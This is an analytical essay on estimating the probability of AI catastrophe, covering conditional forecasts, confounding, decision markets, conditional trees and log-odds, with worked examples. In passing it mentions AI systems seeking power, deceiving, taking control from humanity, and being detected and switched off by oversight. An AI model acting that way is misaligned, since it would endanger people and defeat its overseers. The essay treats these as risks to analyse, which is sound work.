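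People who accept most of the criticism may still find the question useful as a quick test. *In partial defence of p(doom)* gives the example of asking someone at a leading AI company for a number. If the answer is below 1%, the person probably doesn't know the arguments. If it is 80%, they agree about the danger, and the conversation can go straight to what a person in that job should do. The paper argues that the number isn't much use between two people who already know the subject, and that they would do better to discuss how the world might survive. Other defenders say that researchers can seem so cheerful that nobody would guess how worried they are until someone asks for a figure. Calling the risk "high" doesn't convey that worry, because people use the same word for many lesser risks.

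A single probability seems to separate people who think disaster is likely from those who think it absurd, and it does this better than vaguer language would. It works less well for people in between. Someone who thinks racing ahead would probably be fatal, but trusts humanity to slow down, can give the same 6% as someone who thinks AI is fairly safe. A second question, about the risk if humanity races ahead, would tell them apart. A commenter who disagreed with Nielsen put the probability that any human will be alive in a century at 7%, then added that it would be 98% if all AI research magically stopped. He asked whether that, too, was badly misleading. It isn't, because he gave both figures. Yudkowsky, who also dislikes the single number, would have people ask for the conditional figures from the start.

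### An estimate built from branches

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, build a P(doom) whose parts anyone can inspect. They list four ways in which humanity might survive:

- *Technical plateau*: scientific obstacles prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans research that would make it so.
- *Alignment*: extremely powerful AI systems appear, but their goals keep them from destroying us.
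- *Oversight*: some systems do have the goal of destroying us, but people reliably detect them and switch them off.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. The probability of that is the chance that technical plateau fails, multiplied by the chance that a ban fails given that technical plateau has failed, and so on down the list. The three philosophers compare this to tossing up to four biased coins, where the first head saves everyone. They define destruction as extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts thousands of years, or a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, and they look a few thousand years ahead.

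They then calculate the result for several imaginary people. The last column below, which is added to their figures, divides each person's overall probability by her probability that a ban fails. This gives the overall probability she should hold if she learned that no ban would ever succeed, provided the news gave her no evidence about the other three layers.

| | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction | Destruction if no ban succeeds |
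|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Moderate optimist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Alignment fan | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Cultural plateau fan | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Pessimist | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

The pessimist's and the cultural plateau fan's overall probabilities of AI catastrophe differ by 18 percentage points. Assuming no ban, their estimates differ by less than 5 points. Most of their disagreement is therefore about whether humanity will choose to impose a ban, and further research on AI systems would do little to resolve it.

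Multiplication also makes modest differences enormous. The strong optimist gives each layer nine times the chance of success that the pessimist does, but the pessimist's probability of destruction is 6,561 times the optimist's. A more hesitant pessimist, who puts each layer's chance of success somewhere between 0.05 and 0.25, is left with a probability of destruction anywhere from 32% to 81%. (The paper gives 24% for the lower figure, but 0.75⁴ is 0.32.)

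Cappelen and colleagues conclude that it is hard to keep the figure below 5%. Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that either kind of plateau saves us. That leaves a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI, so to get below 5% you must be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight will then work. They think the obstacles to each of these outcomes are too serious for that much confidence. For example, competition between companies and countries makes a ban difficult, since everyone would have to agree to give up the benefits of advanced AI.

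A comment on *In partial defence of p(doom)* warns in general against the *multiple-stage fallacy*, which is splitting an event into so many steps that the product of their probabilities is tiny. Ten layers of safety, each with an even chance of working, would bring the risk down to 0.1%. The method avoids this error only if each probability assumes that all the earlier layers have failed. If the science proved easy, no ban held and the AI systems turned out hostile, people have probably been careless for a long time, so an even chance of perfect oversight looks high. The list may also omit some routes to survival, as the three philosophers acknowledge.

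The ban is a human decision, but the other layers also involve decisions. Alignment may depend on research funding and, they suggest, on whether people treat AI systems as partners or try to dominate them. Oversight will be expensive, and someone has to pay for it. Even technical progress could stall for lack of funds. So the last column of the table is still an average over many choices, although it leaves out the largest.

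The choices also affect one another. Cappelen and colleagues point out that a serious accident might finally persuade governments to ban dangerous research. Suppose safety work prevents such accidents, which raises the moderate optimist's probability that oversight succeeds from 0.5 to 0.6 but lowers her probability of a ban from 0.5 to 0.3. Her probability of destruction rises from 0.0625 to 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.07. Cappelen and colleagues recommend *accident leveraging*, which means preparing in advance to turn any accident or near miss into support for a ban. They don't conclude that anyone should welcome accidents, which do harm of their own.

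An overall figure can't show effects like that one. In a footnote, they suggest that the probability of doom conditional on a safety strategy may be more relevant for choosing between strategies, because the unconditional probability builds in assumptions about which choices we are likely to make. This is a more technical version of Nielsen's objection, though they are willing to calculate the overall figure and he dislikes it.

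### An undefined event and an untested method

Two other complaints are often confused with this one. The first is that "doom" has no agreed meaning. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists human extinction, permanent disempowerment and the collapse of civilisation as the usual meanings. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, adds that people may mean death within ten years, death within two hundred, or death soon after someone builds AGI, which could have very different probabilities. In an example from a comment on King's piece, Alice and Bob both think AI will very probably take control from humanity without killing everyone. Alice counts that as doom and says 90%, while Bob doesn't and says 5%, so they misunderstand each other. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates an AI catastrophe from a permanent existential outcome, since humanity might recover from a catastrophe,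 or might permanently lose power so gradually that no catastrophe occurs. Clear definitions would resolve these ambiguities, but Alice still wouldn't know whether Bob's figure assumes a treaty.

The other complaint is that no reliable method produces the number. Cosmos Institute contrasts it with the work of John Graunt, who used London's parish records in 1662 to estimate that 36 in every 100 children died before the age of six. Anyone could check his sums and test his estimate against the next year's records. Human extinction has no such records, and neither survival nor extinction would show that an estimate of 30% was wrong. Superforecasters have earned trust on questions that resolve within months or a few years, but that may be weak evidence of how well they judge an unprecedented event. This is a reason to treat any P(doom) as tentative, but it applies equally to the policy researcher's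 10% and 50% and to her 40%, so splitting the number doesn't solve the problem. Cosmos Institute would rather researchers tested smaller claims, such as whether a particular training method makes an AI system deceptive.

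## Do conditional forecasts give decision-makers what they need?

A policy researcher gives a government more information by putting the risk of catastrophe at 10% with strong international action and 50% without it than by giving only her overall estimate of 40%. Yudkowsky and several other critics of P(doom) would like everyone to give the risk under each policy so that listeners can compare the policies. The student needed only her 0.8 and 0.3 to decide whether to study that evening. But her example was set up so that studying caused the whole difference between the two numbers. When a government chooses a policy, its reasons for the choice can distort the comparison.

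### The risk under Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) describes a deal between the United States and China to slow AI development. The group calls the deal Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Both countries would ban the rapid automation of AI research, publish how they train their most advanced systems, and let other companies and countries catch up. They would also make sure a rival could destroy the new data centres if the deal collapsed. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

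Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, says in the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that he and his colleagues think something like Plan A is 5–20% likely to happen. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% if it does. He thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI under the current race.

He doesn't say how much more likely than not. If the risk without Plan A were exactly 50%, the overall risk would be

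0.05 × 0.15 + 0.95 × 0.50 ≈ 0.48 if Plan A is 5% likely, and

0.20 × 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.43 if it is 20% likely.

Plan A would lower the risk by 35 percentage points, but a listener who heard only "between 43% and 48%" couldn't know that. This calculation is rough because it treats losing control as a total catastrophe and assumes that the race continues unless the two countries adopt the plan.

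A forecaster also has to specify the alternative. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* suggests asking separately for the risk if people build superintelligence soon, under present conditions and with present techniques. One reader objects that the techniques will have changed by then. The answer could therefore be far too high for the future people expect, and listeners would still mistake it for a forecast of that future.

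Even with both conditions spelled out, a president considering Plan A would need to know whether the 15% is the risk given the news that the two countries had signed, or the risk if she made it her policy to sign. Suppose it is the risk given the news. If the countries would sign only after a frightening accident, their signing would be evidence that AI was more dangerous than people had thought, and the 15% would understate how much the plan itself reduces the risk. If only unusually competent governments could reach such a deal, they would have handled AI well in other ways too, and the 15% would overstate the plan's effect.

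### When good regulation looks harmful

The error can be large enough to reverse the advice. Suppose the danger from AI is either high or low, and forecasters think the two equally likely. The government's scientists know more than the forecasters, so it adopts a regulation 80% of the time if the danger is high and 20% if it is low. The regulation halves the risk of catastrophe in both cases, from 60% to 30% if the danger is high and from 4% to 2% if it is low. In a thousand such situations, the results would be as follows.

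| | Situations | Catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| High danger, regulated | 400 | 120 |
| High danger, not regulated | 100 | 60 |
| Low danger, regulated | 100 | 2 |
| Low danger, not regulated | 400 | 16 |

Catastrophe follows in 122 of the 500 regulated situations and 76 of the 500 unregulated ones.

P(catastrophe | regulation) = 122/500 = 24.4%

P(catastrophe | no regulation) = 76/500 = 15.2%

Regulation seems to add nine points of risk. To find what it really does, suppose someone imposes it, or forbids it, whatever the danger.

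P(catastrophe | do(regulate)) = 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 2% = 16%

P(catastrophe | do(not regulate)) = 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 4% = 32%

Regulation cuts the risk in half, but the conditional forecasts give a higher risk with regulation than without it because of what statisticians call *confounding*. Governments mostly regulate when the danger is high, just as people mostly go to hospital when they are ill.

The 24.4% is a sound forecast. An investor who hears that the government has regulated AI should raise her estimate from the overall 19.8% to 24.4%, because she has learned that the government's scientists are probably worried. The minister already knows what they think, so she learns nothing more about the danger from her own decision. If they have told her that the danger is high, the risk is 30% with regulation and 60% without it. If they have told her it is low, the risk is 2% with regulation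 and 4% without it. In either case she should regulate if the drawbacks are small enough, and evidential and causal decision theorists would agree. She would make a mistake only if she relied on a comparison made by people who didn't know what the scientists had told her.

Forecasters can avoid the problem by giving the risk for each policy at each level of danger, then weighting the answers by how likely each level is before anyone knows which policy the government will choose:

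P(catastrophe | do(policy)) = Σ P(danger level) × P(catastrophe | policy, danger level)

A commenter on *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* thinks the numbers worth discussing are the probabilities of a bad outcome given the facts about misalignment and the strategy people use to reduce the risk, which is almost exactly the last term. The formula gives the right answer only if the forecasters list everything that affects both the choice of policy and the risk. If competent governments regulate more often and also prevent more accidents, the list must include government competence.

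### Markets that advise on decisions

A *prediction market* sells contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 12 cents suggests that traders think the event is about 12% likely. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed using such markets to advise on decisions, an idea he later called *futarchy* when applied to government. Hanson's *Conditional Markets* uses the example of moving troops. Traders bet on war in one market where bets are cancelled unless the troops move, and in another where bets are cancelled unless they stay. The prices give P(war | move) and P(war | stay), which a government can compare.

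Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), objects that conditional forecasts give decision-makers the wrong probabilities. He imagines Robyn Denholm, who chairs Tesla's board, deciding whether to dismiss Elon Musk. The example favours markets because, as *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* points out, American law already gives boards a duty that lines up fairly well with raising the share price. Suppose traders think a new chief executive would be slightly better, but have heard a rumour that Denholm hates Musk and wants to ruin him. If she dismissed him, the rumour would look true, and she might go on to damage the company in other ways. Traders would therefore bet on a lower share price if Musk is dismissed, even though they think the dismissal itself would raise it.

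Denholm could promise to do whatever the market recommends, so that her motives no longer matter. Dynomight argues that prices would still mislead her, because traders may learn something before the market closes. For example, a market might choose which of two coins to flip. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is rigged to land on the same side every time, and traders think there is a 59% chance that side is heads. A contract on each coin pays $1 if that coin lands heads. When the market closes, the organisers flip the coin whose contract has the higher price and refund everyone who bet on the other.

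Coin A is slightly better. But suppose traders know they will learn before the market closes whether coin B always lands heads or always lands tails. If it always lands heads, its price will rise, the organisers will flip it, and the contract will pay $1. If it always lands tails, its price will fall, the organisers will flip coin A instead, and the buyer will get her money back. She is very unlikely to lose money, so she should pay almost $1 for a contract on coin B, even though it is the worse coin.

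Dynomight also proves that changing the payouts can't solve the problem. A cancelled bet returns the stake regardless of what would have happened. Two traders who disagree only about what would have happened in the cancelled cases therefore expect the same profit from every bid and will bid the same amount. The price can't reflect their disagreement, which a decision-maker may need to know about.

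Bolton Bailey tried the coin market with real traders. According to the account that Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025), quotes from Dynomight, traders bid coin B far above coin A, as predicted. By the close, after the organisers had revealed which kind of coin B was, the prices were right. Dynomight then designed a version in which the bias lasts to the end. Each day there is 1 chance in 30 that the market closes and 1 in 30 that the truth about coin B comes out, so the two are equally likely to happen first. While nobody knows the truth, a contract on coin B should cost its probability of paying given that the organisers flip that coin:

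(0.5 × 0.59 + 0.5 × 0.59) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59) ≈ 0.74.

If the market closes before the truth comes out, the organisers will flip coin B, at 74 cents, instead of coin A, at 60 cents.

Hanson agrees that the prices in both versions are badly biased. He calls the cause *decision selection bias* and says he has been warning about it since 1999. It arises when information that comes out after traders set a price influences the decision. To avoid this, he proposes letting people with inside information trade and having the decision-maker announce the time of the decision just before making it. If nobody knows when the decision will come, the market can offer "wait" each day as a third option alongside the two coins.

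In the regulation example, if the government's scientists could trade on what they knew, prices in the dangerous case would move to 30% with regulation and 60% without, and the minister could act on them. But officials with secret intelligence may not be free to trade on it, and a law can take months to pass while new evidence about AI keeps arriving.

Dynomight asked Hanson what assumptions would make market prices settle at P(outcome | do(policy)). Hanson replied that traders and decision-makers should use the same kind of conditional probability, but he took no position on which kind, so his reply doesn't answer the original objection. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* sides with the critics and credits earlier versions of the argument to a blogger called Anders_H in 2015 and to Caspar Oesterheld in 2017. It adds that traders can profit from these bets while the organisation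 using the market is harmed by the bad policies. Dynomight still wants more conditional markets, provided that people read their prices as correlations, like the finding that people with more vitamin D live longer.

### Rewarding forecasts about policies nobody tries

A forecaster who understands causes perfectly may still have a reason to lie, because nobody can check her forecasts for policies the government rejects. Suppose an expert thinks a treaty has a 50% chance of preventing a disaster and voluntary pledges have a 10% chance. The government will adopt whichever she rates higher, then score her forecast for that policy by squared error.

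If she honestly gives the treaty a 50% chance, the government signs it and her expected error is 0.25, the highest possible for an honest forecast. If she says the treaty has only a 5% chance, the government chooses pledges. Her 10% forecast for pledges is accurate, and its expected error is only 0.09. The pledges will probably fail, as she predicted, and she will look like an excellent forecaster. Her false forecast for the treaty will never be scored because the government didn't sign it.

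According to *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026), Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that this is a general problem. If the government always picks the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule makes honesty the expert's best policy in every case. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) gives the remedy, a theorem by Chen and co-authors that a decision market strictly rewards honesty if and only if it chooses at random and gives every option some chance.

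Suppose the government adopts the option with the better forecast 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time. It divides the expert's error by the probability of the option it adopted, so a mistake about an unlikely option counts twenty times over. Her expected error if she is honest is now

0.95 × (0.25 / 0.95) + 0.05 × (0.09 / 0.05) = 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34.

If she gives the treaty 5%, her expected error on the treaty rises to 0.5 × 0.95² + 0.5 × 0.05² ≈ 0.45, and her total is about 0.54. The probabilities cancel out, so she can no longer gain by influencing the choice. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that her expected payoff is the same as if she had taken part in a separate market for every option. This works only if she trusts the government to carry out the lottery.

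Deciding by lottery also removes the confounding. If the government adopts the regulation by lottery, its adoption is not evidence about the danger, so P(catastrophe | regulation by lottery) is 16%, which is the number the minister needs.

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out a drawback, which is that the decision-maker must sometimes choose an option that looks worse. In the regulation example, a 5% chance of not regulating adds 0.05 × 16, or 0.8 percentage points, to the risk of catastrophe. If the catastrophe is human extinction, that is an expected 64 million deaths in a population of 8 billion. A company testing advertisements could reasonably accept sometimes running one that looks worse, but it is hard to imagine a government accepting this added risk.

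Researchers have looked for ways to avoid the lottery. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* models experts who report at the same time, without seeing one another's answers, so none of them knows which option will win. Under certain conditions, that uncertainty makes the lottery unnecessary. A decision-maker could instead ask one expert for a recommendation and pay her according to how well things turn out. But Oesterheld and Conitzer showed in 2020 that a decision-maker who acts on the expert's report can get an honest estimate only for the option she recommends. A minister would learn that she should regulate, but not how much worse the alternative would be.

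None of these payments helps much if the forecaster cares about the decision itself. An employee of an AI company may want to prevent regulation for reasons unrelated to her score, and *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* notes that the lottery can't correct for such a stake. Bets on extinction have a more basic problem, since a trader who correctly predicts it won't be alive to collect.

### Conditional trees

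*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest effort to find useful conditional questions about AI, which used interviews instead of markets. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three highly skilled general forecasters. The interviewers asked each person how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then which earlier events would change that estimate most. A *conditional tree* arranges such events in branches, with a revised estimate at the end of each.

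The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough to settle. They asked eight superforecasters how likely each event was and how they would revise their estimates of extinction risk if it happened or didn't. From this they calculated each question's *value of information*, which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to change her estimate. A question scores low if the event would alarm her but almost certainly won't happen.

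The team then compared 13 of its questions with the 10 AI questions that had the most forecasters on two public platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all 10 platform questions. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025).

| Question | Source | Share of the maximum value of information |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | Interviews | 6.34% |
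| AI systems deprive many people of money, votes or movement | Interviews | 3.55% |
| An AI system seeks power and its developers have to disable it | Interviews | 1.59% |
| Researchers succeed at "superalignment" | Platforms | 0.28% |
| Governments restrict computing power | Platforms | 0.13% |

These figures are preliminary because only eight people rated most of the questions, often very quickly and about events decades away. The superforecasters were also relatively sceptical about AI risk, whereas the experts were very worried and gave extinction an average probability of 17%. McCaslin and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the groups preferred different questions because of their views or their skill at forecasting.

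The trees show decision-makers what to watch for, but not which actions would reduce the risk. Most of the top questions are about warning signs, and even a question about a policy is scored by how much the news would change a forecast, not by how much the policy would change the risk. In the regulation example, suppose the government regulated 69% of the time when the danger was high and 31% of the time when it was low. The risk would then be about 21% with or without regulation. Learning that the government had regulated wouldn't change anyone's estimate, so the question would have almost no value of information, even though regulation would still halve the risk. The low score for restrictions on computing power is therefore not evidence that they wouldn't work.

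Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) posted ten questions based on the study to its public forecasting platform, in a series that runs until 2100. The researchers plan to check whether forecasters change their minds as they said they would, starting in 2030, when the first questions resolve. Metaculus had earlier held a two-day workshop where professional forecasters and specialists evaluated policies for reducing AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *About FRI* also lists conditional policy forecasts among the institute's work. Conditional policy forecasts are closer to what a minister needs, provided the question specifies whether the forecaster should imagine hearing about the policy or imposing it.

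### The least that would prevent extinction

Yudkowsky would rather ask, "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?" People have to answer by talking about actions, and their answers show what they think the problem is. One reader of *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* answered that if building AGI would take far more computing power than today's best models, the minimum was a permanent worldwide halt enforced by a treaty between China and the United States. If someone could build it for less than $50 million, he thought perhaps no policy would be enough. A diplomat can learn much more from that answer than from "my P(doom) is 70%".

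Several readers objected that policies reduce a risk by degrees rather than simply preventing it. One asked whether the policy had to bring the chance of extinction down to 50%, 10%, 1% or zero. Another remembered Yudkowsky saying that he would accept any solution that got it to 50% or less, while a third took the question to mean a risk no higher than that of nuclear war. A defender compared the objection to answering someone who asks how to fix a broken door with the probability that a new hinge will work, when he only wants to be told to replace the hinge. That comparison is weak because people already know how doors work. A better one, which supports the first reader's side, is asking in 1920 for the minimum policy that would stop Germany invading France in the next fifty years.

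Without a stated threshold, two people with identical beliefs can give different answers. Suppose both think the risk of extinction would be 30% if companies had to report their experiments, 16% if they also needed licences, and 1% under a permanent halt. One counts anything below 20% as prevention and answers "licences", while the other wants to get below 2% and answers "a halt". People have the same trouble with P(doom).

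Knowing the minimum policy also doesn't help a government choose when it can't adopt that policy. If a halt is politically impossible, licences still reduce risk by 14 percentage points compared with reporting alone, which may well justify the burden they impose. If a slightly stricter policy than the minimum adds almost no burden, the government should adopt it. Yudkowsky's question is more useful for learning how someone thinks AI could be made safe than for choosing among the available policies.

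### Counting in log-odds

Yudkowsky had earlier suggested a way to measure progress that suits people who expect to fail. In "Death with Dignity" (2022), he proposed that they judge their work by how much it raises humanity's *log-odds* of survival. The odds of survival are the probability *p* that humanity survives divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio:

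log-odds = log₂[p / (1 − p)]

If we measure log-odds in base 2, each doubling of the odds adds one *bit*. Raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the odds, from 1:99 to 2:98, and so adds about one bit. Raising it from 50% to 51% adds only about 0.06 bits. But each change adds one percentage point, which saves 80 million lives in expectation if 8 billion are at stake.

Log-odds let people who disagree about the overall risk agree about the value of a particular safeguard. If a safeguard doubles the odds of survival, a pessimist's estimate rises from 1% to about 2% and a moderate's from 50% to 67%, but both can count the gain as one bit. Log-odds also give the pessimist a reason to keep working on something that looks negligible in percentage points. When a reader blamed the essay for making P(doom) fashionable, Yudkowsky replied that it was about fighting for changes in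 log-odds and had never given an absolute number.

But bits can mislead a funder choosing between projects. Suppose the funder thinks humanity's chance of success is equally likely to be 1% or 50%. One project would raise the chance to 2% if it is 1%, but do nothing if it is 50%. Another would raise it to 60% if it is 50%, but do nothing if it is 1%.

| | Average gain in bits | Average gain in percentage points |
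|---|---|---|
| Project for the bleak case | 0.51 | 0.5 |
| Project for the hopeful case | 0.29 | 5 |

A funder who averaged bits would choose the first project and give up 4.5 percentage points of survival probability, or 360 million lives in expectation. She could use log-odds safely if she first worked out the overall chance of survival with each project (26% for the first and 30.5% for the second) and converted only those two figures. Log-odds always rise when the probability does, so the second project would still rank higher. But she couldn't use log-odds alone to judge whether its benefit was worth its cost, because the value of a bit depends on the starting probability.

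The same confusion appears in a debate about how much the level of risk matters. *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy* argues that any figure above 1% makes AI the most important existential risk, and that refining it further would hardly change which projects people should fund. A commenter replied that it would be more useful to know how much a person can change the figure. The post's author agreed, and added that cutting the risk from 10% to 1%, or from 99% to 90%, would multiply the expected value of the future by ten. That is true only of the second cut, which raises the chance of survival from 1% to 10%, while the first raises it from 90% to 99%, an increase of a tenth. Both cuts add nine percentage points to the chance of survival, so they are worth the same amount of money if survival is equally valuable in both cases.

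Another commenter, who works on setting priorities, said that he would take widely trusted estimates of the risk over billions of dollars for reducing it. Budgets depend on such estimates, and so does the choice between racing to build AGI and slowing down. Someone who fears that a hostile country will build AGI first has to compare the danger of losing to that country with that of an accident at home, and this requires knowing the level of risk under each option. If racing carries a 30% risk of a fatal accident and a 5% risk of defeat by a rival, while slowing down carries 10% and 20%, the totals are 35% and 30%. Slowing down is better if the two disasters are equally bad, but racing is better if defeat is twice as bad as an accident.

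The minister deciding on AI regulation therefore needs P(catastrophe | do(regulate)) and P(catastrophe | do(not regulate)), estimated using everything she knows. She should weigh the difference between them, measured in percentage points rather than bits, against the cost of regulating.
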